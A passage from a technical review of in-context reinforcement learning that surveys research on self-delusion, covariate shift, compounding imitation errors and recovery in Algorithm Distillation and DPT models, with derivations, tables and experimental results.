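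Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each formula, computed exactly without a neural network. In one of the conditioning runs, the learner pulled the same wrong arm in 19 rounds, won five rewards and never tried the best arm. In another, it spent 14 rounds on a wrong arm, and in the third it happened to settle on the best one. In all three runs that treated actions as interventions, the learner chose the best arm in at least eight of the last ten rounds.

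Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested when this happens. They call it *latching*, a naive repetition of past actions, and note that driving researchers had already reported it for steering, braking and acceleration. Their bandit also has five arms. The expert pulls a wrong arm with probability $\varepsilon_{\text{exp}}$. After each pull, the learner receives feedback on whether the arm was right, and this feedback is false with probability $\varepsilon_{\text{obs}}$. They ran both formulas for 2,000 steps over a range of the two error rates, with 100 trials each, and checked whether the learner eventually made more mistakes than the expert.

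The intervening learner matched the expert wherever the signal carried any information. The conditioning learner matched the expert in part of that range and failed in the rest, with a sharp boundary between the two. In one failing case, it picked an arm at random and repeated that choice for the whole run, so it was right a fifth of the time, the same as chance.

A short calculation suggests why the boundary is sharp. Suppose the learner is almost certain of a wrong arm and acts as the expert would if that arm were the best. With $K$ arms, each step changes the log-odds of the wrong arm against the best one by an average of

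$$\Big(1-\varepsilon_{\text{exp}}-\tfrac{\varepsilon_{\text{exp}}}{K-1}\Big)\ln\frac{(1-\varepsilon_{\text{exp}})(K-1)}{\varepsilon_{\text{exp}}}\;-\;\Big(1-\varepsilon_{\text{exp}}+\tfrac{\varepsilon_{\text{exp}}}{K-1}\Big)(1-2\varepsilon_{\text{obs}})\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon_{\text{obs}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{obs}}}.$$

The first term is the false evidence from the learner's own pulls, and the second is the real evidence from the signal. Ortega and colleagues' bandit has $\varepsilon_{\text{exp}}=0.4$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{obs}}=0.25$, which gives $+0.51$ per step, so the false belief gets stronger over time. With the same expert, the sum is negative if the signal is wrong less than about 14 per cent of the time. A small change in either error rate can flip the sign, and over 2,000 steps even a slight average drift determines the outcome.

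The formula also fits a more general point by Vuorio and colleagues, that the damage depends on how much of the evidence about the hidden fact comes from the expert's actions rather than from the world's response. The damage is greatest when the expert acts consistently and the world's response is noisy.

### How this differs from covariate shift

Self-delusion differs from covariate shift in that the correct output for a given input depends on who made the choices in it. After "box 1, box 1, box 1", the correct belief is 0.9986 if an expert made the choices and 0.5 if the model did. A model that receives only the choices can't be right in both cases. In the game without feedback, the inputs don't even change on average, because the model's sequences of choices have the same distribution as the expert's.

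The quadratic bound from the compounding view is little help here because it assumes that the target action depends only on the history, whereas the expert's action also depends on $\theta$. A model can have the lowest possible error on the expert's histories and still keep choosing the same wrong arm for a whole run.

Ortega and colleagues argue that, for the same reason, the bias remains however flexible the model is and however many demonstrations of the same kind it has. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence would not remove the bias, because the hidden fact has influenced how often each sequence occurs.

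Vuorio and colleagues tested this by training a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) to predict the expert's pulls in Ortega and colleagues' bandit, with episodes of 100 steps. Every update used newly generated expert data, so the network could not overfit a small dataset. Averaged over ten training runs, the network's probability of pulling the best arm closely matched the conditioning formula, both on the expert's histories and on its own. On its own histories, it was far less likely than the expert to pull the best arm. A different network, which learned to infer the best arm only from how the bandit responded, closely matched the intervening formula.

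Vuorio and colleagues describe latching as "qualitatively different" from the accumulation of imitation errors, while Swamy and colleagues treat it as a consequence of covariate shift. They seem to disagree mainly about what counts as the input. If the input includes the hidden fact, the expert's action for each combination of fact and history is fixed, and only the frequency of the combinations changes, which is covariate shift. But the model receives only the history, and the right action for a given history changes when the learner generated that history itself. The broader definition, which counts latching as covariate shift, explains why training on the learner's own histories can help with both problems. More demonstrations do not help with both, and the narrower definition explains why.

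The claim that extra demonstrations are useless holds for a model that simply learns to predict the next action, but not for every method. Vuorio and colleagues proved that a different method could find the right policy from demonstrations alone. For each demonstration, it estimates separately how the world responds and how the expert acts. In a new run, it weights each demonstration only by how well its estimate of the world explains the outcomes so far, then uses those weights to average the experts' estimated actions. The weights leave out $P(a\mid\theta)$ by design. The proof requires infinitely many demonstrations of infinite length in which the expert repeatedly tries every action in every state, which an expert who is good at the task would rarely do.

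### Larger tasks and the padlock experiment

Vuorio and colleagues repeated their test in three simulated control tasks. In one, the agent lands a spacecraft whose left and right engine controls may be swapped, and only the expert knows whether they are. Expert data was again unlimited, but recurrent networks that imitated the expert still did much worse than networks that also received the hidden fact. The results show that delusion can occur in richer tasks, but not how common it is, because the researchers had made the environments noisy and the expert's actions comparatively reliable.

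In an experiment by Swamy and colleagues, a simulated two-legged robot had to run at a target speed. The expert knew the target, while the learner was told only whether it was currently above or below it. Seeing recent steps should help the learner work out the target, but a behaviour-cloning model did worse when given the last five steps than when given only the current one. A model trained with DAgger, in which the expert supplies the right action for the learner's own histories, did not get worse. This is weaker evidence for self-delusion than the bandit test. With only 25 demonstrations, ordinary covariate shift could also have contributed, and in smooth motion the previous action predicts the next one well whether or not anything is hidden from the learner.

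Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) measured the false belief directly in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. In their game, a padlock has 15 on-off switches and opens when the switches match a secret code. The switches start in random positions, and the player flips one per turn. Ten bits of the code are the same in every game, and the other five change from game to game. The experts in the training data know the whole code, so they never need more than 15 moves. A small transformer trained on their games can learn the ten fixed bits but can't know the other five.

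An expert's flips of those five switches are always correct, so the transformer learns that the lock opens after such flips, and it predicts the same after its own guesses. Douglas and colleagues compared its predicted probability that the lock would open with the true probability using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree, and got 1.3863. A model that gave success a probability of 1 when the true probability was one in four would get the same score.

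They then let the transformer play, marked the games in which it didn't find the code as failures, and trained it further on these games. The delusion measure fell to 0.1773, about an eighth of its earlier value. Their proof for a game with a single move shows why. Let $s$ be the outcome and $\theta$ the hidden part of the code. From expert games and from its own games, a model learns, respectively,

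$$\sum_\theta P(s\mid a,\theta)\,P(\theta)\,\frac{P(a\mid\theta)}{P(a)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_\theta P(s\mid a,\theta)\,P(\theta).$$

The factor $P(a\mid\theta)$ drops out again, this time because the model chose its moves without knowing the code. The extra training needs only the real outcomes of those moves, not the code.

However, the transformer's success rate at opening the lock rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, compared with 0.05 per cent for a model trained only on random play. A model that no longer predicts that every guess will work still needs a way to search the 32 settings of the hidden switches, and its own games contained few examples of a good search.

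Douglas and colleagues suggest that language models may be prone to the same error. If a model guesses that someone called Maxwell wrote a certain paper, the guess becomes part of the text it continues. People who write such a sentence usually know who wrote the paper, so the model may treat its own guess as evidence. Douglas and colleagues did not test this on language models.

### When past actions hold no hidden information

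In a longer history, the factor for the action at step $i$ is $P(a_i\mid h_{i-1},s_i,\theta)$, where $h_{i-1}$ is the history so far and $s_i$ is the current state. If whoever chose the recorded actions knew nothing about the task beyond what the history shows, this factor equals $P(a_i\mid h_{i-1},s_i)$, which is the same for every $\theta$. It then cancels when the posterior is normalized, so conditioning on the actions gives the same posterior as intervening on them, and there is no self-delusion.

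Lee and colleagues, who introduced DPT, call training histories *compliant* if each action is independent of the task, given the current state and the history before it. They proved that compliant sources lead to the same ideal model if they can produce the same set of histories, whether the actions were chosen at random or by a learning algorithm. Lin and colleagues build compliance into their framework. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) makes the corresponding assumption that the model's own actions do not change the posterior over the hidden parameter.

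A hidden fact causes the delusion only if it is a *confounder*, meaning that it affects both the demonstrator's actions and the world's response. For example, a source algorithm's random initial network weights might make it prefer turning left without affecting how the world responds. A model might infer this preference from its own left turns and keep turning left, but it would then behave just like a source with that preference. The delusion is also weak when the observations reveal the task, because the actions then add little information about it.

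The standard DPT experiments meet the condition. The agent that generated the Dark Room histories moved at random, whatever the goal. In the bandit experiments, Lee and colleagues randomized how often each arm was pulled and often gave one arm extra pulls, but they picked that arm without regard to its reward.

They also trained a second bandit model on histories that contained extra pulls of the best arm. These histories are not compliant, and an arm that appears often in them is probably the best. A model can correctly infer this on new offline datasets with the same bias, and the second model did better on them than the standard one. If it ran online, however, it would generate the history itself, and an arm it had pulled often by chance would look like one an expert preferred. This training would then encourage latching.

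Lee and colleagues' proof that DPT performs posterior sampling uses this effect, although they don't describe it that way. The proof covers a version of training in which the model receives an extra list of states from the current episode, each with the optimal action. In deployment, the model fills the list with its own actions. It therefore treats them as optimal, and for the rest of the episode it acts as if the real task were the one its first actions happened to suit. Posterior sampling requires this, because it picks one plausible task and pursues it for a whole episode. The false evidence is then cleared, which never happens in latching. The next episode starts with an empty list, and the old actions move to the ordinary history, where they don't count as evidence.

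Trained models only approximate this ideal. Chen and colleagues found that sorting a bandit history by reward systematically changed the action probabilities of DPT models, which could not happen in an exact posterior sampler.

For AD, compliance depends on whether the record contains everything the source algorithm learned from. In Laskin and colleagues' bandit experiment, the source algorithm was UCB, which chooses arms using only its past pulls and rewards. If the model receives the whole record, UCB's actions reflect no information hidden from the model.

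### A hard case: one stream from a hundred actors

The source for Dark Room was 100 A3C actors that shared what they learned, but each training history shows only one of them. An actor's moves can therefore depend on the goal in a way that can't be explained from its own history, which violates compliance. Laskin and colleagues do not discuss this, and the argument that follows is inferred from their set-up.

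Suppose that at some stage of training, actors with no reward in their own records go to the correct half of the room 75 per cent of the time because they benefit from rewards other actors have found. An AD model learns that the direction of past moves is a clue to the goal. When the model then runs alone, it happens to spend three episodes in the right half, covering half of the squares there and finding nothing. The probability that the goal is on the right should drop from 1/2 to 1/3. But if the model treats each trip as an informed actor's choice, it multiplies the odds by three each time and reaches a probability of 0.93. It would then keep searching the right half when it should try the left.

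The false belief can't last in Dark Room, because rewards there have no noise. A single visit without a reward rules out a square for good, whatever the model's past moves suggest, so the belief is gone once the model has covered the right half. The model may search in a poor order, but it can't get stuck on an empty square forever, whereas a bandit learner can get stuck on a bad arm.

The published results fit this view. AD did as well in the grid tasks as RL², which uses reinforcement learning to train a network to adapt from memory. Laskin and colleagues used RL² as an approximate upper limit. AD also needed fewer steps in a new task than A3C did. Laskin and colleagues say this is because a single actor's record shows only a small part of the experience behind its progress. The record isn't compliant for the same reason, since the actor improves faster than its own rewards can account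 for.

Information can be missing from the record in other ways. Laskin and colleagues also trained AD on A3C with one actor but kept only every tenth episode, so the actions in the remaining episodes reflected rewards from the nine missing ones. AD still learned faster than its source. Lee and colleagues trained a version of DPT on histories sampled from the records of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, after 1,000 episodes on each task. In a sample from late in training, the agent already acts on what it learned about the goal in episodes that the sample omits. This version did about as well as standard DPT in Dark Room.

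Laskin and colleagues' expert-only baseline is the extreme case, because its training histories left out all the learning. They attribute its poor results to unfamiliar histories. Self-delusion would also predict failure, because an agent's first move in the training histories is a strong clue to the goal. In the bandit experiment, the baseline did better than random choice but worse than AD. A model that stuck with its first arm could also score in that range, because it would still have learned that odd-numbered arms usually give rewards.

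The final scores can't show which of these two explanations is right, and noise-free rewards would hide most of the effect. A better test would use a task with noisy rewards and train two AD models, one on the complete record of a single-actor source and one on single streams from a hundred-actor source. If the second model repeated its own early actions more often than the rewards justified, the missing experience would be the likely cause.

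## The view that imitation from recorded histories is enough

AD models act only on histories they generated themselves and still improve, although both views so far predict trouble for such learners. The mismatch between recorded and self-generated histories may therefore often be harmless. Four arguments support this: the best prediction for a history is the same whoever produced it, recorded learning histories already contain mistakes and corrections, the total loss from imitation errors need not grow with the square of the horizon, and a learner can recover from its errors.

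### One best prediction for each history

Suppose a bandit has a good arm, which pays out 75 per cent of the time, and a bad arm, which pays out 25 per cent of the time. The left and right arms are equally likely to be the good one. If the left arm is pulled once and pays out, it is the good one with probability 0.75. The best prediction from this history is the same whether a random policy, a learning algorithm or the trained model made the pull, although some of them produce the history more often than others.

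Wang and colleagues turned this into a general result. Let $f$ be the policy that chooses the actions in the histories, $P_f(H)$ the probability of a history $H$ under that policy, and $a^*$ the optimal action. A predictor $g$ that incurs a loss $\ell$ on each prediction has the expected loss

$$L_f(g)=\sum_H P_f(H)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(H),a^*)\,\big|\,H\big].$$

If $f$ uses no knowledge of the task beyond the history, changing $f$ changes only the weights $P_f(H)$. A predictor that gives the best answer for each history separately minimises every term, so it minimises the sum under any weights. Its loss is therefore the lowest possible on both the training histories and the histories it generates itself. The same reasoning works for AD, with the source's next action in place of $a^*$, if the source acts only on the recorded history.

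But this predictor is only one of the minimisers, and training may produce another. A history with probability zero adds nothing to the training loss, so the loss doesn't constrain what the model predicts from it. With finite data, predictions from rare histories are nearly as unconstrained. A learner that has found the best arm routinely pulls it 20 times in a row, but a policy that picks at random among five arms repeats one arm for 20 pulls only about once in 19 trillion tries.

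The model must also be able to represent the ideal predictor. Suppose it can't tell two histories apart because the transitions that differ have dropped out of its context. The left arm is best with probability 0.9 after one history and 0.3 after the other. Under log loss, the best single prediction for both is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how often each history occurs. That average is 0.894 if the first history accounts for 99 per cent of such cases in training, but it should be 0.6 if the two are equally common in deployment. Wang and colleagues state this condition themselves, along with the condition that the data be infinite.

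Wang and colleagues proved that in some pricing and bandit problems with continuous actions, even the ideal predictor under squared loss falls short of the best choices by an amount that grows in proportion to the horizon. For example, suppose a shop faces one of two equally likely markets. At price $p$, it sells $2-p$ units on average in the first market and $0.8-0.2p$ in the second. The best price is 1 in the first market and 2 in the second, so the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 1.5. At that price, the shop sells 0.5 units on average in either market. If the random variation in sales is also the same, the shop never learns which market it is in and keeps charging 1.5.

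Wang and colleagues did not see this failure in their experiments. They suggest that a trained transformer's small deviations from the ideal predictor work as exploration. In the example, a price of 1.4 would sell 0.6 units in the first market and 0.52 in the second, which is enough to eventually tell the markets apart. An imitation error can therefore help an in-context learner, and the bounds on compounding error don't account for this. The problem is less likely with discrete actions, because the model explores by sampling.

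### Learning histories that contain failure and recovery

Experts who never make a mistake can't demonstrate how to recover from it, such as how to steer back into a lane. A learning algorithm performs badly at first, so its history includes many bad episodes and what the algorithm did after them. Training on these histories gives Algorithm Distillation (AD) an advantage over ordinary imitation of experts, and the original AD results are the main evidence for this advantage.

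Laskin and colleagues trained AD on 2,000 learning histories for the grid tasks. These tasks included Dark Room, a harder version of it with a 17 by 17 grid and a single reward for reaching the goal, and Dark Key-to-Door, in which the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Dark Key-to-Door has 6,561 possible tasks, fewer than 2,000 of which occurred in training. In Watermaze, a three-dimensional maze, the agent receives camera images and searches for a hidden platform. For this task, they used 4,000 histories from DQN, another standard reinforcement learning algorithm, running with 16 parallel actors.

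AD matched RL² in the grid tasks, and in Watermaze it came within 13 per cent of RL²'s final score after a billion training steps. AD learned faster than its source algorithms, although these eventually scored slightly higher. Each source run trains a separate network for its task, while AD uses one set of weights for all tasks.

The grid tests lasted 1,000 episodes, and Laskin and colleagues found that a context of two to four episodes was enough for nearly optimal learning in Dark Room. At that size, the model replaces its whole context at least 250 times in a run. If each set of self-generated episodes made the next set a little worse, the damage would have ample time to build up, but AD still reached the level of RL².

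"In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation" (AD) reports some Dark Room runs that started with a context the model had not produced. The context held episodes from the source algorithm's records on held-out tasks, taken at stages from nearly random to nearly expert. AD improved on each of these policies until it was close to optimal, and it improved faster when the starting policy was better. So a context full of poor play did not keep the model playing poorly, as it might have if the model simply matched the skill level in recent episodes.

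The expert-only baseline had the same network as AD and equally long contexts. Given the same pre-filled contexts, it improved slightly at first and then stayed near the level of the policy it was given. With an empty context, it failed to improve in Dark Room, the harder Dark Room and Watermaze, which Laskin and colleagues attributed to the lack of exploration in its training data. Its scores rose a little in Key-to-Door because the agent starts each episode in a random place, sometimes right beside the key, so the model occasionally found the key without searching.

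These comparisons support learning histories over expert histories, but they are weaker evidence about self-generated ones. The weak episodes in the pre-filled contexts came from the source algorithm, so they were the kind of failure that AD had trained on. A model's own failures could look different. It might search half the room thoroughly and then search the same half again, which the source may never have done. The expert-only model also lacked examples of both recovery and search, and the final scores can't show which mattered more.

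Recovery late in a run is a harder test because most of the source's failures happen early, among other failures, whereas a trained model can make a mistake after a long series of successes. The A3C source had a small bonus for keeping its actions random, so its later episodes probably contain some isolated mistakes and the moves that corrected them. A source that became fully deterministic would provide no such examples.

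### Bounds without quadratic growth

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the cost of imitation need not grow with the square of the horizon. Their method is ordinary behaviour cloning with the log loss, the same loss that AD uses. Let $R$ be the largest possible total reward in a run, $n$ the number of recorded runs, and $|\Pi|$ the number of different policies that the model can represent. If the expert is deterministic and one of those policies is the expert's, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

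$$J(\text{expert})-J(\text{model})\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward. The horizon does not appear. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R=T$ and the loss grows in proportion to $T$. If a run earns a single reward at the end, the bound is the same at any length.

The proof counts runs rather than steps:

1. Take the probability that the model would choose differently from the expert at least once in a run. The two produce the same run up to the first difference, so this probability is the same on the expert's runs as on the model's own.
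2. A run without a difference loses nothing, and a run with one loses at most $R$.
3. The log loss summed over a run is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all the expert's actions in that run. Minimising it fits whole runs, and the chance of a flawed run falls in proportion to $\log|\Pi|/n$, without a factor of $T$.

This is compatible with the quadratic bound. Suppose one run in a hundred contains a single departure. If each run has 100 steps, the per-step error $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001 and $\varepsilon T^2$ is 1 step, which is also what step 2 allows. The loss grows quadratically with run length if $\varepsilon$ stays the same. In the setting of Foster and colleagues, $\varepsilon$ falls as runs get longer, because a longer run also contains more examples of the same policy.

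Avoiding quadratic growth in $T$ requires the model to use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. If it had to learn a separate rule for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow in proportion to $T$ and the quadratic growth would return. The lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues concerns experts that can follow a different rule at each step, so the two results are consistent. Foster and colleagues also proved that with shared parameters, no method can improve on their rate for every class of policies, even if it can consult the expert during training.

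Randomised experts are harder to imitate. If every step can earn a reward, the number of runs needed for a given accuracy can grow as $T^2$, again whatever the method. The growth is linear if no single action can change the expected total reward by more than a fixed amount when the expert takes over afterwards.

#### Do the bounds cover in-context learners?

The theorem holds for any number of states, so the whole history can serve as the state. Foster and colleagues do this for language models, where the state is the prompt plus all the words so far. In AD, each step adds an action, a reward and an observation to the history. If each training history comes from a freshly drawn task and the source chooses each action using only the history so far, the source is a policy whose state is the history, and the theorem applies.

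Foster and colleagues' guarantee for whole runs, which also holds for randomised sources, improves on the bound of Lin and colleagues. Lin and colleagues add up errors step by step and get an error proportional to $T^2/\sqrt{n}$, while the guarantee for whole runs leads to $T/\sqrt{n}$. For a model that copies LinUCB, the number of training histories then has to grow only as fast as $T$, not $T^3$. Over 100 steps, that means roughly a hundred histories instead of a million, ignoring constants and the size of the network.

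However, the size of the network matters. Lin and colleagues showed that a transformer can run a version of LinUCB, but their limit on the complexity of such transformers, the counterpart of $\log|\Pi|$, grows roughly as $T^{3.5}$. Smaller networks may be enough in practice, but a policy that has to process a longer history may be more complicated, and the bound would then depend on the horizon through $\log|\Pi|$.

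The bound doesn't cover DPT, because some other policy chose the actions in its training histories. It also doesn't cover AD when the source algorithm acts on experience missing from the recorded history, as one of A3C's parallel actors does, or when the model's context is too short to hold all the experience the source used.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by varying the horizon in four tasks, scaling rewards so that the expert's total stayed about the same. The horizon ranged from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated figure learns to walk, and in the Atari game BeamRider. As the horizon grew, the loss barely changed in Walker2d, fell slightly in BeamRider, and rose slightly in a car game with obstacles. It clearly rose in the fourth task, which was to complete a sequence of brackets so that each one closes in the right order.

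Of the four tasks, the bracket task is the closest to in-context learning, because a small transformer chose each symbol based on everything before it. Foster and colleagues attribute the rise to the expert's policy, which has to be more complicated for longer sequences. A rough measure of complexity, based on the size of the expert network's weights, did increase with length. This fits the theory, but it also means that the theory doesn't rule out a similar rise when longer histories make the task itself harder.

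Training also has to be very accurate. Foster and colleagues show that the bound still holds under imperfect optimisation as long as the excess log loss, summed over a whole run, is small. An excess of only 0.001 per step adds up to 1 over 1,000 steps, and the bound then allows the entire reward to be lost.

### When no available model is exactly right

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied misspecification, where the model can't represent the expert exactly. Their examples include a model that receives only the current state while the expert uses the full history, and a small model that copies a large one. A truncated context causes the same problem in AD.

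They measure the distance between the model's runs and the expert's with the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that never overlap. There are cases where some available model is within $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}^2$ of the expert, but training with the log loss picks a model whose distance is at least of order

$$\min\left(1,\;\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}^2\,T\right).$$

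More data does not remove this factor of $T$, which can arise when choosing between two flawed models. Suppose a deterministic expert acts for 1,000 steps. The first model copies the expert perfectly in 999 runs out of 1,000, but in the remaining run it gives the right action a probability of only 0.1 at every step. The second model gives the right action a probability of 0.998 at every step of every run.

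| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Average log loss per run | 2.30 | 2.00 |
| Share of runs with at least one wrong action | 0.1% | 86% |

The second model has the lower log loss, because the first has a high loss at each step of its one bad run. If a perfect copy were available, its log loss would be zero and training would select it over both.

Rohatgi and colleagues then asked whether a better training method could avoid the problem. One statistical method, using only the expert's recorded runs, keeps the error within a constant multiple of the best available model's error at any horizon, so the records contain enough information. But the method has to compare whole runs under every pair of candidate models, which is impractical for a large network. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that, for a simple class of sequence models and under a standard cryptographic assumption, no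 efficient algorithm can come close to this guarantee.

Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that any method that fits one step at a time can do worse than the best available model by a factor of order $T$. This includes some methods that query the expert on the learner's own runs. But the proof uses an extreme example, as they point out. The best model's distance from the expert is $2^{-T}$, which for 100 steps is less than $10^{-30}$, so even a hundred times that distance is negligible. The result for the log loss doesn't depend on such tiny distances, so it is the more serious objection to AD.

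The horizon-free bound explains how imitation can work over long runs, and the misspecification result explains how it can fail even with unlimited data. Neither gives a way to measure how badly a particular transformer is misspecified, so one has to run the model to find out which result applies.

### Errors that heal

The worst case for compounding error assumes that the first slip spoils the rest of the run. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $T=100$, that costs about 37 steps. Now suppose that after a slip, the model has a probability $r$ of getting back on track at each later step. The expected number of wrong steps is

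$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+r}\left(T-\frac{(1-\varepsilon-r)\left(1-(1-\varepsilon-r)^T\right)}{\varepsilon+r}\right).$$

With $r=0.1$, a slip lasts ten steps on average and the total falls to about 8.4. The model makes slightly fewer errors in the early steps because every run starts on track. After a few dozen steps, it is wrong about one step in 11, and the total grows linearly.

| Recovery probability per step, with ε = 0.01 | 100 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
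|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.2 | 114.3 | 901 |
| 0.01 | 28.7 | 75.9 | 476 |
| 0.1 | 8.4 | 17.4 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 20 |
| 0.1, but one slip in ten never heals | 11.8 | 32.0 | 400 |

Even a modest ability to recover makes a large difference, and AD's training histories contain many recoveries. But the last row shows that being unable to recover from some kinds of slip greatly raises the cost over long runs. If one slip in ten is permanent, the cost over 1,000 steps more than quadruples, from 90 to 400. Over 100 steps it rises only from 8.4 to 11.8, which a short test could easily miss.

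The model also assumes that $r$ stays the same however many mistakes the history contains. This is doubtful for an in-context learner, because a long series of mistakes in its context could make recovery less likely.

#### Recovery in generated text

Language generation offers early evidence that models can recover. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), later retitled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, He, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model writes better after real text than after its own. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles, then had it continue real passages, passages it had written, real passages with the words shuffled, and random words.

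If exposure bias builds up, a model should do better when it continues real text than when it continues its own, and the advantage should grow with the length of the passage. He et al. divided the score after real text by the score after the model's own text, so a ratio of 1 means that real text gives no advantage. For BLEU, the ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 for passages of 20 to 60 words, with no upward trend. On a measure of diversity, real text had a small advantage, which rose from 0.2 per cent at 20 words to 0.8 per cent at 60.

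The model even wrote fairly good sentences after shuffled text, which He and colleagues took as a sign of self-recovery. But the recovery was incomplete. The advantage of real over shuffled text grew from 5.9 per cent in BLEU at 20 words to 10.2 per cent at 60, so heavier damage to the history did more harm. The model's own passages may have caused little trouble because they were close to real text, not because the model could recover from errors.

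These scores also don't measure whether the text is true. In one sample, the model continued an article about an air force officer, Frank Headlam, by writing that he became chief flying instructor at "Moth City". An invented posting doesn't make the next sentence less fluent, but in a task with a right answer, the same kind of mistake could make everything that depends on it wrong.

Later work on such tasks found less recovery. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested language models on long series of simple steps and found that past errors in the context make further errors more likely, an effect it calls self-conditioning. Asking the models to check their own work did not fully remove the effect. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped, because this left fewer of the models' own errors in their input.

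That remedy worked because each step of the task depended only on the current state. Shortening an in-context learner's context would remove old mistakes, but it would also remove the evidence the model learns from.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) also reports that in the Qwen3 family, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, larger models were just as prone to self-conditioning as smaller ones. The effect disappeared when the models reasoned before each answer. So extra computation at each step brought recovery in these tests, but better imitation through scale didn't. AD and DPT models, as originally designed, choose each action from the history without such a reasoning step.

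## How much drift is measured when learners run on their own histories

The simplest way to look for drift is to run a model for a long time and see whether its score falls, but the result is hard to interpret. Later steps may be harder, and long inputs can confuse a model even when everything in them is correct. A difficult task can also cause both the early mistakes and the late ones. Even a steady or rising score can hide a growing number of avoidable errors, because an in-context learner gains information as it goes.

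### What a clean test needs

A clean test compares the same model on the same task at the same step and changes only the history. For an AD model, one could let the source algorithm choose the first $t$ actions in one run and let the model choose them in another, then check the model's next action in both. Let $e(h)$ be the distance between the model's action probabilities after history $h$ and the target's. The harm from self-generated history at step $t$ is then

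$$G_t=\mathbb{E}_{h_t\sim\mathsf{Alg}_\theta}\big[e(h_t)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{h_t\sim\mathsf{Alg}_0}\big[e(h_t)\big],$$

with $\mathsf{Alg}_\theta$ for the model and $\mathsf{Alg}_0$ for the procedure that filled the training histories. Both histories are empty at the start, so $G_0=0$. If drift does harm, $G_t$ becomes positive and grows.

The target has to use the same history that the model received. Otherwise, a learner that happened to collect little information would score worse for lacking it. This is easy in a bandit, because an algorithm such as UCB can choose the next arm from any record of pulls and rewards.

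A transformer gives the same output for the same input, no matter who wrote that input. So authorship can matter only through the history's content or through labels that mark some of the text as the model's own. Researchers can therefore also write mistakes into a history themselves. This lets them control the number of mistakes, but planted mistakes may not resemble the ones the model would make.

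### Bandit learners compared with exact posterior sampling

Chen and colleagues tested small DPT models on three kinds of bandit. Two had five arms and runs of 500 pulls, with normally distributed rewards in one and rewards of 0 or 1 in the other. The third had ten arms and runs of 200 pulls, and each arm's average reward depended on two known features of that arm. The models acted on histories they generated themselves and on fixed histories. Depending on the bandit, the fixed histories came from either a random policy that mixed the arms in random proportions or Thompson sampling (posterior sampling for bandits).

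Ideally, DPT would act as an exact posterior sampler. In the five-armed bandits, such a sampler's action probabilities depend only on how often each arm was pulled and its total reward. Sorting the history by reward, or replacing each arm's rewards with others that have the same sum, therefore cannot change them. Chen and colleagues made these changes to 5,000 histories at each of several lengths. DPT's average action probabilities shifted by a statistically significant amount in every test, on both supplied and self-collected histories. A version of the network designed to ignore order was unaffected by sorting, but its probabilities still shifted when the rewards were replaced.

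The second test checks whether an agent's current probabilities equal the average of its later ones over the futures it predicts. They should, because an agent that expects to be more confident in an arm tomorrow should already be more confident in it today. DPT doesn't predict rewards, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that do. DPT′ predicts the best arm together with its reward, while GDPT learns to predict the next pull and reward in histories from Thompson sampling. DPT′ failed in every setting. GDPT failed in 78 of 80, and both of its passes came on histories it had collected itself.

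The failures of DPT′ are weak evidence, because an exact learner could fail this test too. Suppose the left arm always pays 0.5 and the right arm always pays either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The learner's current belief that the right arm is best is therefore 1/2. In half of the futures that DPT′ predicts, the right arm is best and pays 1, which would raise that belief to 1. In the other half, the left arm pays 0.5, which would leave the belief at 1/2. The average later belief is 3/4, higher than the current one. This happens because DPT′ predicts the rewards of a player who already knows the best arm, which is the mistake behind self-delusion. GDPT's training doesn't have this flaw.

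The sorting test does not consistently show models departing further from the ideal on self-generated histories, as we would expect if those histories caused the failures. Its rejections were stronger on self-generated histories at all six lengths when rewards were normally distributed, but stronger on supplied histories at all six when rewards were 0 or 1.

The altered histories were also unrealistic, since no policy produces rewards in ascending order and the replacement rewards varied about twice as much as real ones. The tests show that trained DPT models aren't exact posterior samplers, but give little evidence about drift. When GDPT acted on its own histories in the bandit with normally distributed rewards, it lost about as much reward as Thompson sampling did, so its departures from exact posterior sampling did little harm there.

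### One model with and without a supplied history

*Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger DPT-style model, with 928 million parameters, trained on 209 tasks in ten domains, including robot control, driving and the heating of buildings. The model started with an empty context in the online test and received 2,500 transitions from an expert demonstrator in the offline test. Scores are scaled so that 0 per cent is random play and 100 per cent is the demonstrator's level.

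On the training tasks, the supplied transitions raised scores in all ten domains, by 4.1 per cent on average. On 46 unseen tasks, runs with supplied transitions and runs with an empty context scored about the same in eight domains. The empty-context runs did worse in Meta-World and Bi-DexHands, which both involve handling objects with robot arms or hands. With supplied transitions, the model scored 102 per cent on unseen driving tasks, 100 per cent in ControlGym and 92 per cent in SinerGym (two other control domains), and 78 per cent in CityLearn, which involves managing the energy use of buildings. With an empty context, it scored 85 per cent on Meta-World training tasks in which only the goal positions were new.

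The difference between the conditions combines two effects. One is history mismatch, since the model's own history may be unfamiliar to it. The other is that an expert's history shows how to do the task, while a model with an empty context has to work this out, so it would do worse at first even with no mismatch. Polubarov and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to weak exploration.

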